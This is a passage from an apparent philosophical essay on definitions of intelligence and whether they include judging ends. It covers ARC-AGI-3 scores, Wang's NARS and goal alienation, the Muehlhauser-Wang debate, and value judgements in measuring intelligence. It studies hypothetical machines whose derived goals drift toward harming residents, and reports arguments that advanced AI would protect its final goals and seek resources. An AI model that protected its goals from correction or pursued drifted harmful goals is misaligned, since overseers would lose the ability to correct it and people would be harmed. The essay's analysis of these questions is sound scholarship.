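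Models seem to have gained skill at these puzzles by training on similar ones anyway. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the successful reasoning. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or say which colour each number stood for.

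In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with 135 turn-based games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic idea. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) emphasizes that they also have no instructions or stated goals, so a player has to discover what counts as winning.

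The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this test and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. To score an AI system on a level, the foundation divides the baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result, with a cap on the credit for using fewer actions than the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

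This measure is cruder than Chollet's formula. It counts actions instead of bits of information, and sets no limit on how long a system can take between actions. It also depends on choices like his task weights. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first. Because of the squaring, a system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% instead of 50%.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model on its official leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By late July, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, and OpenAI reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings turned on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that these settings let the model retain its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations.

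The newest results are hard to summarize in one number because memory matters so much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives two scores, each from a different "harness", the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it selects. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories. EconoTimes was still giving both scores on 28 October. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

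The Standard figure is better for comparing models because it comes from a common setup. Whether the adapter makes Astra look more intelligent than it is depends on what the adapter adds. A harness can contain human knowledge about how to play, which counts as priors under Chollet's definition. The foundation found that one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. A memory setting helps the system keep what it has learned but supplies no strategy for the games. The Decoder reports that Chollet considers general-purpose settings fair if they are available to all users and were not developed for the benchmark.

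ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the benchmark's organizers don't regard this as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world.

### Finding a goal and judging it

If working out an unstated goal counted as judging ends, Astra would already judge ends about as well as people do. Some of the foundation's own descriptions suggest that it does count. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that the games test, and defines it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" without explicit instructions, guided partly by the agent's "own intrinsic drive". In a later post about prizes for the best entries, ARC Prize says that the games reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective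 isn't clear".

The games' design supports a more modest description. A developer wrote a win condition into each game's code, and every model is told in the official prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model therefore has its final goal from the start, but it lacks a fact about the game, namely which arrangement of the grid counts as winning. It can be mistaken about this, and the mistake shows when the game doesn't move to the next level. *OPINE-World* (2026), which presents a system for playing these games, treats a failed plan as a "goal-relevant counterexample", much as a scientist treats a failed prediction. *MAP* (2026), which also tests systems on ARC-AGI-3, calls the ability "goal inference". By September, ARC Prize itself was describing goal-setting more narrowly, as identifying "target future states with only sparse rewards".

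So the model infers the details of an end that someone else has set, which doesn't require judging whether that end is worth pursuing.

A player that gets no useful feedback until it finishes a level has to choose its own goals along the way, perhaps pushing a block into a corner because that looks promising. It chooses such a goal only as a means of learning how the game works or winning. If the block turns out not to matter, the player drops the plan without reconsidering whether to win.

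A deeper, philosophical objection is that inferring facts and judging ends are not opposites. If Parfit is right that there are truths about which ends are worth having, judging an end also means getting a fact right. Even so, the two can concern different facts. The player has to find out what the developer coded as a win, and a judge of ends has to find out whether there is good reason to bring that about. The second question hardly arises in an abstract game, since nothing depends on where the coloured squares end up.

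The question of whether to pursue the win condition would arise if completing levels had consequences outside the game. Suppose that every completed level sends a digger to a beach on Boracay, and that both counters know this and know how it affects the residents. Both work out the win condition equally fast, but the revising counter then stops while the fixed counter keeps playing. ARC-AGI-3 gives the revising counter zero for each level it leaves unfinished, the same score as a player that never understood the game.

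In the human trials, participants received a fee for attending, plus $5 for each game they solved. A few rushed through the games, often abandoning hard ones to try more of the easy ones. The foundation attributed this to a misunderstanding of the incentives and excluded their sessions from its analysis. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how efficiently people solve games when they try. But some of these participants may have understood the incentives and preferred quick money to a hard puzzle, and the benchmark has no way to represent a player who understands its aim but has a different one.

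Games with hidden goals may still exercise an ability that judging ends requires. A good player has to treat its current target as a possible mistake and abandon it when the evidence suggests it is wrong, and a machine that could never do this would be poorly equipped to reconsider its final goals. In the games, though, the evidence is always about the win condition, and the player can confirm its guess by reaching the next level. The sand counter has no such check on its goal, because counting every grain on Boracay correctly would not show whether the count was worth making.

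Designers could try to test whether a machine can judge ends by adding levels that a player has good reason not to win and giving credit for refusing. But they would first have to decide which reasons were good. A machine could then learn to predict their decisions from the scores, so refusing at the right moments would become another hidden win condition.

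## Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, where goals change with experience

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019), a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has too little knowledge and too few resources for the problems it faces. Legg and Hutter, Russell and Chollet all rate a machine by an external measure of success. Wang does not, and he expects an intelligent machine to end up with goals that nobody gave it. Of the four definitions, his comes closest to rejecting the idea that a machine's ends are given.

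### Wang's criteria for a definition

Like Rapaport, Wang separates definitions that record how people use a word from working definitions, which set a target for research. He judges working definitions by four criteria that he and Chen both take from Carnap: similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

For Wang, similarity means that a definition of intelligence has to cover an average human being and leave room for animals, groups and extraterrestrials. It should also exclude a program that sorts a list, which most people don't consider intelligent. An exact definition doesn't rely on equally vague words, such as "mind" or "wisdom", without defining them first. Engineers can use a fruitful definition to decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore, and a simple one is easier to use. The criteria can conflict, and Wang admits that researchers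 weigh them subjectively. He claims only that some working definitions are better than others, not that his is the correct one.

These criteria make it hard to include the judgement of ends in a definition, but they don't forbid it. Anyone who included it would have to state exactly what counts as a good reason for having an end, and Parfit and Williams could not agree on that. The similarity criterion may favour including it, since many people, as Wang observes, associate "intelligent" with "creative" and "autonomous".

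### Too little knowledge and too few resources

Wang's definition depends on three conditions, which he calls the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources, or AIKR.

- The system is finite. Its speed and memory stay roughly constant, so it has to manage them.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and a solution loses value the longer it takes.
- It is open. Nobody restricts what people may tell it or ask it to do, as long as they use a form it can read.

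A sand-counting machine on Boracay would face all three conditions if its owner unexpectedly asked for a report on the island's crabs by noon, a storm was approaching, and its map of the beach turned out to be wrong. It would have no existing procedure for the report and no time to consider every way of writing it.

"Insufficient" is a stronger word than "limited". A pocket calculator has very limited memory, but enough for every sum it accepts. Wang makes this point against Herbert Simon's bounded rationality. A system could cope with its limits by accepting only tasks it can already do, and AIKR rules this out. Wang also thinks Russell's bounded optimality falls short because it selects the best program from a given set, whereas a system under AIKR has to work out how to solve each problem as it goes, without knowing how much time it will have.

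Wang counts a machine's knowledge as insufficient if it falls short when the machine starts work, even if the machine goes on to solve the problem. He accepts that a system may have enough knowledge and resources for some easy tasks, but thinks such tasks don't really require intelligence.

A system can therefore perform very well without showing any intelligence in Wang's sense. He contrasts intelligence with computation, which he defines as following a predetermined procedure that turns each valid input into an output and can be repeated exactly. The opposite of intelligence, he writes, is "having a constant and invariant ability", which in animals people usually call instinct. A chess program that examined every possible continuation would play perfectly, but Wang thinks people don't usually regard such brute force as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

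Wang applies the same reasoning to AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score for universal intelligence. AIXI has infinite computing power, so it never has to decide what to leave out, and Wang therefore considers it not intelligent at all. Legg and Hutter had considered adding resource limits to their definition and concluded that this would be "either superfluous, or wrong", because people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit. This shows that speed matters, but it doesn't show that people give extra credit to someone who gets the same answers in the same time with a smaller brain.

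Wang's definition has an odd result. A sand counter that learned everything relevant about Boracay would count better than ever, but its work would no longer require intelligence. Wang can say that the machine still has the capacity, just as a surgeon remains intelligent when an operation becomes routine. He also accepts that a fixed procedure is often simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a stable environment. In a completely unpredictable one, neither works. Intelligence has the advantage where things change, but not too fast or too radically.

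### Adapting without succeeding

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean "the attempt, not the consequence". A system adapts when it uses past experience to predict what will happen and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. If the future differs from the past, the adjustment may make things worse, but it still counts as adaptation.

Suppose the sand counter has seen the north beach stay dry on fifty mornings and stores its equipment there. The next morning, a freak wave washes everything away. Wang would judge the decision by the fifty mornings. Under Russell's definition, the designer's measure of success would also allow for bad luck, since it is averaged over many possible histories. But that averaging requires a known probability for each kind of environment, and Wang thinks a system under AIKR can't count on having such probabilities.

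Wang's definition therefore contains a norm about using evidence and resources well. He calls it "relative rationality", meaning the best that the available knowledge and resources allow. One system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring knowledge in more forms, reorganizing it in more complicated ways or adapting more efficiently. Wang doubts that a fixed set of problems could always measure this, because engineers can prepare a machine for the test and leave it unable to learn anything else. This makes his definition harder to test than Chollet's, but nobody has to choose tasks and weights.

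A system still has to adapt for some purpose. Wang describes adaptation as using limited resources to meet unlimited demands, and he explains where those demands come from when describing the machine he has been building.

### Goals in NARS

The machine is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS. It has no axioms, in the sense of statements that it treats as permanently true. Each belief summarizes some of its experience and remains open to revision. As Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, explain, two numbers measure the evidence for a belief:

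f = w⁺ / w and c = w / (w + k)

- w⁺ is the amount of evidence in favour of the belief, and w is the total amount of evidence for and against it.
- f is the frequency, the share of the evidence that is favourable.
- c is the confidence, which rises towards 1 as evidence accumulates.
- k is a constant that controls how quickly confidence rises. It is 1 in the examples below.

If the counter has found dry sand on eight of ten visits to the north beach, f is 0.8 and c is 10/11, or about 0.91. After a hundred visits with the same proportion of dry days, f would still be 0.8 but c would be about 0.99.

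When two beliefs about the same statement conflict and rest on separate evidence, NARS pools the evidence. When their evidence overlaps, NARS chooses one belief to avoid counting the same observation twice.

*The self-organization of goals*, a section of Wang's online book, describes two kinds of goal in NARS. Original goals come from outside the system, and the system produces derived goals from its existing goals and beliefs. Wang counts the innate drives of people and animals as original goals, and all their other motives as derived.

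In an example from Wang, Li and Hammer, NARS learns that Michael sold a car and then got rich, and guesses that selling a car makes people rich. This belief has frequency 1 and confidence 0.31. NARS also has the goal of being rich, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, so it derives the goal of selling a car, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.28 (roughly 0.31 × 0.9). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such guesses are often wrong. NARS corrects them when it learns of people who sold cars and stayed poor.

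When NARS derives a new goal, it first adjusts the "desire-value" of the event the goal concerns, which sums up how desirable that event is given all the goals NARS has considered. If one goal favours selling the car and another favours keeping it, both contribute evidence. NARS pursues only events whose desire-values are high enough, so it may derive a goal without pursuing it.

Goals also compete for time and memory, and none gets all the processing it could use. NARS gives each task a priority and is more likely to select higher-priority tasks at each step. When a store of tasks is full, NARS drops the task with the lowest priority.

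Artificial intelligence research usually treats goals differently. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of course notes on NARS, objects that researchers usually describe a goal as certain, static and complete, whether as a desired state or as a reward function. Wang and Hammer argue in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* that decision theory and reinforcement learning assume knowledge and resources that a general-purpose system lacks. Hammer (2022) compares a NARS-type system with Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, and notes that the goal in reinforcement learning is usually a fixed utility function.

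### A goal that outlives its purpose

A means can turn into an end. Suppose, for example, that the sand counter runs on NARS and has the original goal of keeping its battery full, held with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. It has stayed near the charger eight times, and its battery stayed full each time. If each occasion counts as one unit of evidence, its belief that staying near the charger keeps the battery full has frequency 1 and confidence 8/9.

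The machine derives the goal of staying near the charger. Multiplying the confidences, as in the example of the car, gives 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. By the formula for confidence, that is worth 4 units of evidence, since 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. To decide whether to act, NARS combines frequency and confidence into a single number:

expected desirability = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

For staying near the charger, this is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.9. If the designers have set the threshold for action at 0.7, the machine stays near the charger.

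An engineer then installs a battery that will last for years without charging. The original goal is now satisfied wherever the machine goes, so the machine doesn't need to derive anything more from it. But the 4 units of evidence for staying near the charger remain, and so does the goal of staying there. That goal weakens only when other goals count against it, such as counting the sand on a distant beach, which requires leaving the charger.

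| Event | Evidence for staying | Evidence against | Frequency | Confidence | Expected desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine derives the goal | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| An engineer replaces the battery | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Counting one distant beach requires leaving | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Counting another requires leaving | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Visitors start leaving spare parts by the charger | 7 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

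After the second distant beach, the desirability of staying falls below 0.7 and the machine leaves. It returns when staying near the charger begins to serve another purpose. The example leaves out priority. If the machine is busy with other things, the charger goal may fall to the lowest priority in the store and drop out before any evidence counts against it.

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called this kind of independence the "functional autonomy" of motives. Wang thinks it happens in every intelligent system, and he uses "goal alienation" for cases in which a derived goal has little to do with the goal it came from or even interferes with it. If the new battery needed yearly servicing on the other side of the island, a machine that never left the charger would eventually run out of power.

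Wang gives two reasons for letting derived goals become independent. A system with limited memory can't efficiently keep track of how every goal arose and check that history each time it acts. With limited knowledge, it also can't be sure that a derived goal is useless once its parent goal is gone. The parent may come back, or another goal may need the same thing, as in the spare parts example.

Wang also thinks that much of what people admire in one another comes from goal alienation. People now enjoy music and games for their own sake, whatever purposes these once served, and many of the most successful scientists and athletes love the activity more than the fame or money it brings. He concludes that a ban on goal alienation would also ban intelligence.

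### Whether the machine has recognized a reason

The machine first derives the charger goal for a good instrumental reason, which is that staying near the charger keeps the battery full. That reason is gone after the engineer replaces the battery. The machine now pursues the goal as an end because it no longer connects the goal to its original reason. It has not found a new reason, and it has never considered whether being near a charger is worth wanting for its own sake.

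NARS can detect that two of its goals conflict, but it has no way to detect that all of them are worthless. Wang writes that a system evaluates objects and events with respect to its own goals, which depend on its original goals and its experience. Wang could point out that a desire-value is a kind of truth-value. It measures the evidence for the statement that an event is desired, so NARS appears to hold beliefs about what is desirable and to revise them when the evidence changes. This resembles Parfit's view that people can be right or wrong about what is worth wanting. But "desired" in NARS refers to an imaginary event that stands for everything the system wants overall, so the evidence that staying near the charger is desired consists of other goals that call for it.

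Suppose the counter already has the goal of keeping people safe. When it learns that digging ruins the lives of Boracay's residents, it derives the goal of not digging, and it stops if the evidence is strong enough. A follower of Williams could reasonably describe this as recognizing a reason, because the machine has reasoned from a goal it already had. If the counter has no goal connected with the residents, it gains a belief from the same news but its desire to dig stays as strong as before, and Parfit would say it has missed something.

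NARS can also stop for no good reason. By default, a goal that a user enters has frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, which is equivalent to 9 units of evidence. If the goal of counting sand has those values and someone enters the opposite goal without explanation, there are 9 units on each side. The frequency falls to 0.5, as does the expected desirability, which is now below the threshold. The counter stops just as it would if it had learned about the residents and cared about them, but unlike the revising counter, it stops only because someone entered an opposing goal.

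Even so, the two counters may rate differently under Wang's definition. The fixed counter never gives up its final goal. If this means none of its goals can ever drift, Wang would deny that it is intelligent. Under the other three definitions, a fixed goal is not a defect in itself.

Under Wang's definition, the fixed counter gets a lower rating because it is rigid, not because it ignored a reason to stop. A third machine, the drifting counter, shows this. It starts out chasing residents away because they interfere with the count. Chasing them works so well, and serves so many of its other goals, that the machine keeps doing it after the count is finished. Experience has changed its goals for the worse, but by Wang's definition it is still as intelligent as the revising counter, provided that it uses its experience and resources equally well.

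The fixed counter may not have to be that rigid, since it could acquire and lose dozens of derived goals while its goal of counting sand kept returning, much as hunger does in people. Wang lists biological drives among the goals that appear periodically. Since people are his model of intelligence, his definition can't require every original goal to fade.

The derivation process does not favour good goals over bad ones. If NARS had learned that Michael robbed a bank and then got rich, it could have derived the goal of robbing a bank with the same confidence of 0.28. Evidence about robbers who stayed poor would weaken the goal, but evidence about the harm to their victims would weaken it only if NARS had a goal that the harm frustrated. Wang acknowledges that goals derived from benign original goals may have evil consequences, because the beliefs that connect them only summarize experience.

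NARS has some protection against bad goals, because it rewards goals that are promising and fit well with the others, and penalizes those that are exhausting or deviate from the rest. This could eliminate a goal that keeps defeating the system's other purposes. But goals can fit together well and still be terrible, and the drifting counter's goals do fit together.

### Muehlhauser and Wang on final goals

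Goal change was also the main disagreement in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), an exchange of letters from April 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, which studied the safety of artificial general intelligence, wanted researchers to speed up work on safety and slow down work on making machines more capable. For this purpose, he and his co-author Anna Salamon had defined intelligence as an agent's capacity to use resources efficiently to optimize the world according to its preferences.

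Wang thought that the machines they had in mind would never be built. Muehlhauser replied that his own definition was broad enough to include both machines that work with insufficient knowledge and resources and machines like AIXI, since both could use resources efficiently to achieve goals. Wang answered that breadth isn't always a virtue in science, and that few conclusions drawn from AIXI apply to his own system, NARS, because the two differ in so many ways.

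Wang's main claim was that nobody can make an intelligent machine safe just by designing its goals carefully. He compared designing a safe machine to requiring parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals. The goals a machine derives depend on its experience and may not follow logically from the goals it started with. Even if they did, people would first have to agree on what the machine should want, and they seldom agree on such large questions. A machine with excellent goals can also do damage in a new situation because it doesn't know enough. Wang therefore expected safety to depend mainly on education.

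Muehlhauser accepted that a machine's instrumental goals would change with experience. He denied that its final goals would, because an advanced machine would have an instrumental reason to protect them, as Bostrom had argued. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to play through *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, one could be fairly confident that it would do so, whatever it learned on the way. On this view, Wang has shown only that a machine changes its means, and he is wrong to conclude that its ends will change too.

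Wang ended the exchange without answering this objection, saying that each side had made its beliefs clear. His terms are open to the criticism because "original" and "derived" describe where a goal came from, while "final" and "instrumental" describe why the machine pursues it. The two distinctions often coincide, since a derived goal usually begins as a means, but they don't in the charger example. Staying near the charger is a derived goal, and it is also a final goal once the machine pursues it for its own sake.

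The best reply to Muehlhauser comes from Wang's account of why derived goals become independent. To protect its final goals, a machine has to identify which of its goals are final, and it may not be able to if it can't keep a complete record of how its goals arose. An instrumental goal can become final without the machine detecting the change. The original goal may remain, but it now competes with others, so knowing it is no longer enough to predict what the machine will do.

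Wang develops this reply in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012). He criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that a machine might keep its goals stable through many rounds of modifying itself. Wang argues that a machine could be sure of this only if it knew exactly what its actions would lead to, which no machine with limited knowledge does. He agrees with Stephen Omohundro that machines with very different goals will probably want to protect themselves and acquire resources. But a machine that wants resources need not put them above everything else. Wang would let such goals form but try to keep them from becoming dominant.

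This reply works against the claim that all of a limited machine's final goals will stay the same, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that one of them might. Remembering the history of ten thousand derived goals may take too many resources, but marking one original goal as permanent takes very little memory. The machine could give that goal special protection and still be finite, work in real time and accept tasks of any kind. Wang argues that a machine that derived only goals provably consistent with its original ones would have no intelligence. However, that restricts how the machine forms new goals, and it could form them freely while keeping one old goal. Muehlhauser also expects a machine to protect its goals more successfully as its knowledge and resources grow. Whether these could ever be sufficient is partly an empirical question that the definition of intelligence doesn't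 settle.

### Intelligence and morality

Muehlhauser and Wang disagree about whether final goals will last, but neither makes judging them part of intelligence. Muehlhauser's definition takes an agent's preferences as given. Wang told him that intelligence is "morally neutral". He argued that designers can start a machine with any goals, and that machines with the same design and initial goals can develop very different goals after different experiences. His first reason is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, although Wang expects the starting goals to matter less over time.

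Wang took the same position ten years later in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from Stockholm, where Wang, Hammer and Johansson (2022) write that a system's intelligence and morality are "largely independent of each other". They expect a combination of design, configuration, education, socialization and evolution to deal with most of the moral problems that NARS raises. They also cite experience with NARS against the claim that computers can only pursue given goals and so can't be original or autonomous. These statements are compatible, since a machine can depart from its given goals without judging them, as the sand counter does when it grows attached to its charger.

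Teachers could make a machine of this kind sensitive to the residents' suffering by giving it enough experience of helping people that helping became a goal in its own right. It might then stop digging when it learned of the harm. Teachers who preferred a ruthless machine could use the same process to make it enjoy driving people from their homes. Both machines would get equal credit for learning under Wang's definition, so the teachers, like Russell's designer, have to decide which ends are good.

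Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis uses Wang's work in keeping with this neutrality. Armstrong treats intelligence as a normatively thinner concept than reason, and finds even the word "intelligence" too rich in connotations. One replacement he would accept is the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources, for which he cites Wang. Like Wang's definition, this does not require a machine to judge whether a problem is worth solving. But it changes Wang's idea slightly, because solving problems effectively requires success and adaptation in Wang's sense does not. A machine that learned carefully from experience and then lost everything to a freak wave would have adapted without solving its problem.

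## Values in the ordinary concept of intelligence and in its measurement

Armstrong wanted to replace the word "intelligence" because its connotations are too rich. The most obvious one is approval. Several philosophers argue that this approval is part of the concept and affects how scientists measure intelligence in people and machines. If they are right, the everyday word may already imply a view about which ends are worth having, even though the technical definitions leave that judgment to an evaluator, a designer or a teacher.

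### Intelligence as a thick concept

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. They mean intelligence as a matter of degree, as when a tester ranks one pupil or program above another. They compare it with open-mindedness. Calling someone open-minded describes how she tends to act and also praises her for responding to new evidence as a person should. They also compare it with health, which the World Health Organization defines as complete well-being and not merely the absence of disease.

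The argument that people's values help determine which abilities count as intelligence comes largely from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who wrote in 2002 about antiracist and feminist criticism of IQ research. She thinks this is why definitions of intelligence vary between cultures and among experts within one culture. Disagreement alone doesn't prove her point, since biologists also disagree about what a species is, and calling something a species doesn't express a value judgment. How people have used the concept of intelligence supports her case better. In a 2020 paper, Stephen Cave draws lessons for artificial intelligence from how IQ has helped to justify domination.

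The word "intelligence" can even refer to different levels of ability. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, observes that in everyday speech it usually means exceptional intelligence. Alan Turing had a more ordinary level in mind in 1950, when he proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in typed conversation. On Kabbach's reading, a machine must make the mistakes normal people make to pass. A misspelled word would therefore help the machine in Turing's test, even though a judge looking for intelligence to admire would count it as a fault.

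### How values enter a measure

Researchers who design a test have to choose its tasks. Binet and Simon designed their 1905 test to help schools identify children with learning difficulties, so they needed tasks related to schoolwork. Developers of benchmarks for machines also have to choose tasks. SuperGLUE, a benchmark for language models, averages the scores on eight tasks to measure progress towards "general-purpose language understanding". HELM, a later benchmark, includes a test of whether a model can detect toxic language, and its developers say they chose tasks for their social importance.

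The choice of test material can determine who does best. The psychologist Robert Serpell asked Zambian and English schoolchildren to copy shapes in different materials. The English children did better with pencil and paper, the Zambian children did better with strips of wire, and the two groups did equally well with clay. An average of the three results would depend on the weight the tester gave each material, just as a machine's score on Chollet's formula depends on the task weights.

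Some psychologists hope to avoid this problem by measuring *g*. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman used statistics to estimate a hidden factor, *g*, that varies along with performance on all of them. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* accounts for at most about half of the variation in IQ scores, and that psychologists also study narrower abilities, such as working memory, whose number and names change with the set of tests. Psychologists also have to choose which tests to use to estimate *g*. Their choice matters less if very different sets of tests rank people in nearly the same order, which they can check. But they can't use statistics to show that what the tests have in common is what is most worth measuring.

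In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) find similar choices in definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", which seems to give little weight to unpaid work such as looking after one's own children. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. But Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard this omission as a value judgement because it treats mental work as more important than physical work.

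Some of these claims are less striking than they sound, because Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li use "ethical values" to mean any considerations about which actions or outcomes are worth pursuing. In that broad sense, measuring rainfall also depends on ethical values, since somebody thought rainfall was worth measuring. But a meteorologist can identify rain without knowing what people care about. The more interesting claim is that values affect what counts as intelligence, and the disputes over wire, coffee and childcare are better evidence for that.

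Values also affect how researchers decide whether a test is valid, that is, whether it measures what it is supposed to. Psychologists often defend IQ tests by showing that the scores predict health and success at school and work. Whether the scores predict these outcomes is a question of fact, but psychologists choose the outcomes because people care about them.

*The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues, 2001), a study of Luo people in a Kenyan village, illustrates how much the choice of outcome matters. It reports that the Luo language expresses intelligence mainly through four words, *rieko*, *luoro*, *paro* and *winjo*, which appear to reflect two underlying qualities, cognitive competence and social-emotional competence. Peers, teachers and other adults rated children on them. Only the ratings for *rieko* and for cognitive competence correlated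 with scores on Western ability tests and with school results in English and mathematics. A psychologist who wanted to predict school results could reasonably call the Western tests valid, but they would be little help in finding the children whom the village considered socially competent.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think that values should also influence how much evidence a test needs. British schools once used intelligence tests to decide which children would get a longer, more academic secondary education. A child with a misleading score might lose years of schooling, so it would have been reasonable to demand stronger evidence for this use of the test than for its use in a laboratory. Philosophers call this reasoning the argument from inductive risk.

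A test can also influence the results of later tests. If a school gives its best teachers to the pupils with high scores, those pupils will probably score well again, even if the first test measured nothing important. Something similar may have happened in AI research. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involve matching sequences, which suits transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Success on benchmarks attracts money and better software, so nobody knows how well a rival approach would do with the same investment. This feedback could happen without anyone having a view about what machines ought to do, but researchers make a value judgement when they decide whether to correct for it, perhaps by adjusting scores for the computing power each developer used.

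Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li hold that ethical values should help decide which tasks and standards researchers use, but that researchers should then judge the findings only by whether they are likely to be true.

### What people mean by "intelligent"

To study the ordinary concept of intelligence, psychologists asked people in a college library, outside a supermarket and at a railway station to list behaviour typical of intelligent or unintelligent people (*People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, Sternberg, 1980). Other members of the public and experts on intelligence then rated the items. In *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, Sternberg (1985) reports that the public's ratings fell into three groups, which he calls practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence, and that the experts' ratings were similar. Social competence included accepting others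 for what they are and admitting mistakes.

So these Americans' concept of intelligence did have a modest social side. The fixed counter could admit every counting error and accept the residents as they are while digging up their beach.

In the 1985 study, Sternberg compared intelligence with creativity and wisdom. He had 97 professors and 17 other adults list behaviour typical of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. Then 285 professors and 30 other adults rated how typical each behaviour was. The table gives the correlations between the ratings for each pair of qualities. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

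| Group | Intelligence and wisdom | Intelligence and creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Art professors | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Business professors | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Philosophy professors | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Physics professors | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Other adults | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Philosophers were the only group who thought intelligence was more like creativity than like wisdom. Each group rated its own list of items, so comparisons between groups are rough, and only about a third of the professors replied. Still, philosophers who separate intelligence from good judgement about ends, as Bostrom does, may be relying on a distinction that other people draw less sharply.

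Sternberg then asked 40 Yale students to sort the most typical items into piles of those likely to occur together in a person. For intelligence, the results included being motivated by goals, seeing which goals are attainable and accomplishing them. For wisdom, they included fairness, concern for others, taking the long view and offering solutions "on the side of right and truth". The lists overlapped a good deal, with reasoning clearly and solving problems important in both, but the items closest to judging ends were on the wisdom list.

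Intelligence and wisdom also related differently to test scores when 30 adults from New Haven rated themselves. Those whose self-ratings were closer to the ideal intelligent person did better on a nonverbal intelligence test, with a correlation of 0.48. Resemblance to the ideal wise person had almost no correlation with scores on that test (−0.01), but it was associated with higher scores on two tests of social understanding. The sample was too small for precise estimates.

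Some other languages have a single word for much of what these Americans divided between "intelligent" and "wise". Serpell and his colleagues asked adults in a Chewa community in rural Zambia which of the children they knew well had *nzelu*, and concluded that the word combines mental quickness with social responsibility. *Is Non-Conformity WEIRD?* (Clegg, Wen and Legare, 2017) cites this work and a study of the Kokwet in Kenya, who consider helpfulness and obedience key parts of *ngom*, their word for intelligence. Lozi elders in western Zambia told an interviewer that *ngana* includes respect for elders and obedience to rules.

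Speed is not a universal part of the concept either, despite the time limits on intelligence tests that Wang points to. The psychologist Mallory Wober found that rural Baganda people in Uganda rated *obugezi*, their word for intelligence, as slow, while urban schoolteachers rated it as fast.

Technical definitions of intelligence leave out the social responsibility that is part of *nzelu*, but it is less clear that they leave out part of what the English word ordinarily means. *Nzelu* covers roughly what English speakers call intelligence, skill and wisdom, so the Chewa and the Americans may value the same qualities and divide them up differently. Serpell's results would not be surprising if *nzelu* were translated as "wisdom".

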